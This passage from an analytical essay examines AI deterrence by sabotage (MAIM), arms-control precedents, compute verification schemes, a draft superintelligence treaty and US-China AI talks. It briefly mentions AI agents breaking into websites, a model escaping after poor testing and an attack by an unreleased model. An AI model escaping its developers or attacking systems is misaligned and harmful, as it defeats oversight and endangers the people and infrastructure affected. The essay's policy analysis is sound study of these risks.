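Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly justify sabotage. They say that in most projections this process would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would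 have to be.

That comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while a company could automate the last of its AI research without anyone outside knowing. It might automate a little more each month, so the forbidden activity would have no clear starting date. METR could judge how fast Anthropic was advancing because the company had invited it in. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement without the company's cooperation, about people who might be trying to mislead it.

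David Abecassis makes the objection more precise in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do, and that it may gain abilities after training. He also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

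Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. This may be true, but deterrence would still depend on the inspections it is meant to encourage. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as a very large data centre. Abecassis of MIRI recommends something similar, but would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. That limit would be easier to monitor, but would give up some of AI's benefits.

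### Would sabotage work, and work again?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or train its models somewhere else. Abecassis of MIRI says a developer that notices tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of its model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both without stopping either.

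Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic that sabotage would work. They say security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money the developer could have spent staying ahead.

A capable state could probably delay superintelligence, but preventing it altogether would be much harder. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work and each successful attack destroys three months of it. One successful attack a year would stretch the project to about 32 months. To stop it completely, the saboteur would have to succeed every three months while the developer kept repairing the weaknesses that earlier attacks had exploited.

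Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If a project costs 1 and is worth 10 when nobody stops it, trying brings a gain on average unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If the project is worth 100, the threshold rises to 99%. MAIM rests on the idea that superintelligence would bring world domination, and the more valuable the prize, the less states will be deterred by sabotage that is likely but not certain to succeed.

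Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Rivals could reserve their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods, which would encourage the racing state to choose safer ones. That state would also have to spend heavily on protection, and if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended.

But tightening a project's security isn't good evidence of hostility. Anthropic spent part of its six-week delay fixing thousands of security flaws, which any careful company should do. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better security to keep powerful models away from terrorists, and the same measures would often make it harder for a foreign government to sabotage a project.

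Covert sabotage could even cause the accident it was meant to prevent. If it damaged a model without the developers noticing, they could release a system less predictable than the one they meant to build.

### Two states and an uncertain threshold

Suppose that states A and B are both working on advanced AI, and A reviews B's progress from time to time. In one review out of ten, B is about to cross a dangerous threshold, and in the other nine, its work is harmless. A's spies never bring back conclusive evidence, so A has to decide how much evidence it will demand before it attacks. Over 1,000 reviews, the results might be:

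| Evidence A demands | Dangerous projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 10 | 180 |
| Moderate | 70 | 30 | 45 |
| Strong | 40 | 60 | 9 |

If A acts on weak evidence, it misses few dangerous projects, but two in three of its attacks hit harmless ones. If it waits for strong evidence, it attacks few harmless projects but misses 60 of the 100 dangerous ones.

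A's best policy depends on whether sabotage works and how often it leads to war. The next table shows the policy that leads to the fewest disasters in 1,000 reviews. Each war and each crossing of the threshold counts as one disaster, which assumes that they are equally bad for A. If A never attacked, there would be 100 disasters.

| Chance that an attack leads to war | Best policy if sabotage always works | Best policy if sabotage works half the time |
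|---|---|---|
| 10% | Act on weak evidence (37 disasters) | Demand moderate evidence (about 77) |
| 30% | Demand moderate evidence (about 65) | Demand strong evidence (about 95) |
| 50% | Demand strong evidence (about 85) | Never attack (100) |

If a state thinks sabotage is effective and unlikely to start a war, it has good reason to attack even on weak evidence that a rival is building superintelligence. The conditions that make the threat of sabotage most credible therefore also produce the most mistaken attacks.

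B is also watching A. Suppose both projects are harmless and each state reviews the other's twice a year for five years, making 20 reviews in all. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 99% when both states act on weak evidence, 64% when they require moderate evidence and 18% when they require strong evidence. This risk would give each state a reason to hide even harmless work, which would leave the other with worse evidence and lead to more errors.

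States also face pressure to attack early. Mazarr argues that if one side reached superintelligence before anyone struck it, it could then block the attack. A state that waits for strong evidence may therefore wait too long. Under MAD, by contrast, a state whose forces can survive a first strike has time to check a warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that such dangers come from the race itself, since states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think a state without much AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. That is a fair point, and inspections would reduce both kinds of error in the example. But if each government also has a doctrine of striking first and has attacks prepared, its rival has more to fear from it and less time to check a warning.

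### From sabotage to war

Mazarr quotes a warning that he, Rehman and Mueller made earlier about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Fear of escalation could make the threat of sabotage empty. In 2018, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might therefore accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. In that case there would be no sabotage, and the race would continue.

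Hendrycks and Khoja say the ladder reduces this danger because a state can begin with mild interference and give its rival a chance to back down. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect governments to agree once they understand what superintelligence could do. But a government that believes its own project is safe and peaceful may regard even a small attack as aggression and respond with a larger one.

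The milder steps may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Better security would then push a worried rival towards the most dangerous option.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, gives reasons to doubt that such a war is close. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the three writers think this could change if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

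A state in the lead might have its own reasons to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars fought to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars fought to deny them to a rival.

### Alternatives to sabotage

The claim that MAIM is already in force looks weak. In April 2025, Abecassis wondered why states weren't yet threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Mazarr later judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden, decisive AI advantage. States could be sabotaging projects covertly, since sabotage can look like an ordinary software bug, but a threat can't deter a state that doesn't know about it.

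Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise *not* to attack each other's AI projects. They would gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach, which aims to get through the race without disaster rather than to win it or slow it.

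Such plans should make war less likely, but they don't slow AI development. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across different fields, so no single advance would bring total dominance. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, his plan leaves a state with few ways to stop a reckless rival. He also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would protect them from attack but make it harder to tell whether anyone had crossed a limit.

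A state might also hold back without being threatened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause, and calculates how much they must stand to lose before a moratorium serves their own interests. The situation resembles a stag hunt: fear of the danger and trust in each other can lead both states to pause without either attacking the other's data centres. Sabotage would matter only if one state doubted the danger or the other's promise.

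### Enforcing caution, or adding a danger?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims. Delaney is about 70% confident that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If both held, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

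These are one researcher's guesses, but they help to weigh MAIM's benefit against its harm. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a successful standoff would halve it. A 25% chance of success would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points on average. MAIM would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a major war by more than that, assuming war and an AI catastrophe were equally bad. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept a larger increase, because even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The benefit would shrink if both countries spent the extra time repairing data centres and preparing the next attack.

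On its own, MAIM seems more likely to add a second danger than to enforce caution reliably. It requires states to attack over a threshold they can't clearly see, using methods that may only delay a rival. The threat of sabotage would be less dangerous if it enforced an agreed limit on something visible, such as very large concentrations of chips. A state could then respond to a breach that inspectors had seen, rather than to its spies' guess about what a model might soon be able to do.

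## When have states agreed to hold back a weapon, and kept to it?

Before anybody can enforce a limit on AI, states have to agree on one and find a way to check that everyone keeps to it. Their attempts to do this with nuclear and biological weapons have had very mixed results.

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | INF Treaty (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
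| Who could defect | In practice, the United States and the Soviet Union | Dozens of states with enough industry to build a bomb | Any state with competent biologists | The two superpowers |
| Could others see cheating? | Only with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Often, though Iraq hid a programme for years | Hardly at all | Yes, while inspections lasted |
| What each side gave up | Americans: their monopoly, but last. Soviets: their bomb project, first | Most states: the bomb. Five nuclear powers: only a promise to negotiate disarmament | Weapons that the United States had already renounced | 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles |
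| How it ended | The United Nations never put it into effect | Still in force, with four nuclear-armed states outside it | Still in force, after a huge Soviet violation | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

### Four attempts at control

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was in control. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and to leave inspections until later.

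Whichever side acted first would have been exposed. The Americans could have kept their bombs after the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped its project, or Soviet scientists could have carried on in secret after the Americans destroyed their bombs. A better proposal might not have helped, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb, and he had one by August 1949. But any agreement between a country leading in AI and one trying to catch up would raise the same question of who has to stop first.

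The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There are nine today. Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the difference doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. American protection also reduced West Germany's and Japan's need for nuclear weapons, and American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan from building them.

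Still, the treaty has a great advantage in that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large and unusual plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can therefore learn a lot by tracking a few materials. But it missed Iraq's secret programme, which ran alongside the sites its inspectors visited and came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs, took them apart and then joined the treaty.

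The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then expanded its germ weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

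A programme of that size could stay hidden because the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and would put its biological defences and companies' trade secrets at risk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 of them while inspectors watched. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and others like it with stabilizing East-West competition. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that China, which had never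 signed, was free to build such missiles. The treaty kept these missiles out of Europe for many years, but it ended over suspected cheating and China's rise.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse open inspections because inspectors see more than they came to check. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack the base. This would explain why even a state that meant to keep its word might not let inspectors look wherever they liked. The usual explanation for failed arms control, that states fear secret cheating, does not account for this. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to build up its own forces.

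Here is a much simpler version of their model. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. It will keep to the agreement only if the chance of detection is at least 75%. Now suppose that the inspecting state would lose 20 by attacking, and that inspections certain to catch any cheating would also reveal secrets worth 25 to it in an attack. If weaker inspections reveal proportionally less, the inspecting state gains from attacking only when the chance of detection exceeds 80%, so both sides can accept any chance between 75% and 80%. But if the secrets are worth 40, it gains from attacking above 50%, and no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

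Negotiators can escape this trap by making cheating less valuable. A few hidden warheads matter much more if the limit is zero than if it is a hundred. If cheating were worth only 5 in the example, a 33% chance of detection would be enough to make an agreement possible again.

States can also design inspections that reveal less, as the INF negotiators did. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept them because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial secrets. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

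Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks. That fits the argument of Vaynman's latest book that uncertainty caused by political change at home can help enemies reach an agreement (New Books Network, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*).

Iraq shows what can happen when nobody finds such a design. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

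States can limit some weapons without inspectors. The great powers were able to limit battleships between the world wars because a battleship took years to build and was usually in plain view. They couldn't agree to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The superpowers failed to agree on a nuclear arms freeze in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, when each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

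The Biological Weapons Convention fits this theory poorly. The theory predicts that states will agree to a treaty without inspections only where they can detect cheating by themselves or have little temptation to cheat. The United States could not see inside Soviet laboratories. It may have signed because it thought germ weapons were of little use to anybody, and so misjudged how tempted the Soviet Union would be to cheat.

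### The missile gap

States can also race because they are wrong about how far ahead a rival is. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans came to believe it was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

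In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, and the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's government had already committed itself to a larger force, and despite the new estimate it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the weakness that had been exposed.

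Secrecy helped the Soviet Union look strong, but it also gave the United States a reason to build. AI is easier to observe in one way, since anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But companies use their best models internally for months before release, and the public can only guess how good those are. A government that overestimates a rival's secret model could start a rush to build that better information would have prevented. Accurate information isn't always calming, though, since METR's evaluators found that Anthropic really was speeding up.

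### What could inspectors check?

AI today resembles the INF case in some ways, because only a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, can train a frontier model. But medium-range missiles had no civilian use, so giving them up deprived nobody of medicine or income, whereas the chips that train a dangerous AI system can also help to design drugs. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are easy to count, with cyberweapons, which are not.

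AI hardware is closer to the warship, since large installations are hard to hide. A hundred thousand top chips draw well over a hundred megawatts, and satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The most advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that very few factories can make them. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory, but they would also have to find those already sold or smuggled. If a country had a million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 20,000 would still be enough to train a model with more than three times the computing power that went into GPT-4. That would take about a hundred days with the chips running at 40% of their top speed.

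Checking what the registered chips are doing is harder, but the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records showing how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and check that their snapshots match the records.
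4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

Random checks can detect an illegal run even when inspectors examine only a small share of a country's chips. If the run uses 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who examine 500 at random have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that was used. The snapshots could be digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the model that don't reveal it. They would serve much the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory.

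A 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six layers of checks that could back one another up. Some rely on security features inside AI chips, some on separate devices attached to the chips, and some on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. Governments would also worry that a foreign monitoring device could steal their models or switch off their data centres.

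Algorithms, like germs, are hard to monitor. A better training method can be written in a notebook or memorized, and a small experiment doesn't need a building that would show up in satellite images. Inspectors also can't verify a government's private intentions, though a good agreement would make it hard to act on bad ones.

Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match an earlier model's performance with about 1/22 of the computing power. A limit might therefore gradually stop protecting anyone, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

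### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models that are safe. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

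Running at 40% of top speed, 16 of these chips would reach the limit in about five years, so the threshold of 16 is more reasonable than it looks. The 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example would reach it in a day and a half. But 16 chips draw only about as much power as a handful of homes at peak use, so inspectors would have to cover universities and small firms as well as giant data centres.

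The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, so that better algorithms don't undermine the limit. This ban is the hardest part to enforce. The IAEA's tracking of nuclear material is a fair precedent for the rules on chips, but the research ban looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Watching researchers that closely could expose military and commercial secrets, and it would give governments a good deal of power over scientists.

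Scher and his colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and warn that it would work less well if AI advanced much further before governments signed it. A partial version might still help. If a secret training run on hidden chips took three years instead of three months, intelligence agencies would have more time to find it, just as they once had years to notice a battleship being built.

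### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese talks on AI are at a much earlier stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how a first attempt went wrong in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

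That November the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of informal talks between experts for the agreement. Such talks let people discuss sensitive ideas without committing their governments. In May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore a channel for emergencies.

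The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September, after Xi Jinping visited the White House. Their nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also promise another exchange in November and a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

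Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might count. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

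The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had set out the American aims a week earlier. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could be useful even between rivals, since a country gains little if the other side's model escapes because of poor testing.

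Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in every major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult because, from abroad, an attack that a machine launched by itself looks just like one that an officer approved with a click.

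Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described the trip as producing more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying he wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

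So neither country has yet given up anything that would slow AI development or accepted a limit it could break. The channel might still keep Beijing from mistaking an accidental break-in by American AI agents for sabotage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

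### Could the United States slow down alone?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that China was about 6–7 months behind the United States in AI, and that the gap would be 13–14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. It challenged the assumption, usually made by opponents of a slowdown, that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead.

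It compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy older training data cheaply, use published ideas and steal secrets. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to draw on.

Much of the estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone would give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that other kinds of drafting cut it a little further. But ChinaTalk also thinks the true gap may be about two months wider than the gap between release dates, because American companies hold their best models back for longer.

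The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown might reduce the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if each adds the same amount to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. Halving the computing power of the American companies would then cut their lead from 6.5 months to about 3.25, if distillation still saved China as much time as before. That is a large loss, but the United States would still be ahead. If the *growth* in American computing power were halved for a long time, the loss would keep increasing.

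ChinaTalk argues that making companies wait longer before releasing models would have even smaller downsides, and might widen the true gap, since China would have fewer new models to learn from. But it acknowledges that this wouldn't slow capability growth. A delay also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

The argument also depends on how much Chinese companies can still learn from American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, leaving more room to slow down. But delaying releases would then do less to hold China back, because Chinese companies would already be learning less from American models. Chinese engineers might also invent more if they had less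 to copy. ChinaTalk doubts that this would close the gap, since companies with more chips can run more experiments.

The AI Futures Project thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than even a 14-month lead would allow. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland writes that the group doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help.

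Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He counts MIRI's draft among the agreements worth seeking. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

ChinaTalk and Lifland could therefore both be right. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that going first would be less risky for the United States, which might help with the problem that made the Baruch Plan fail. But they don't show that going first would get China to negotiate.

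The American lead in AI depends heavily on China's shortage of chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they also give Beijing a reason to think that an American proposal for limits is a trap.
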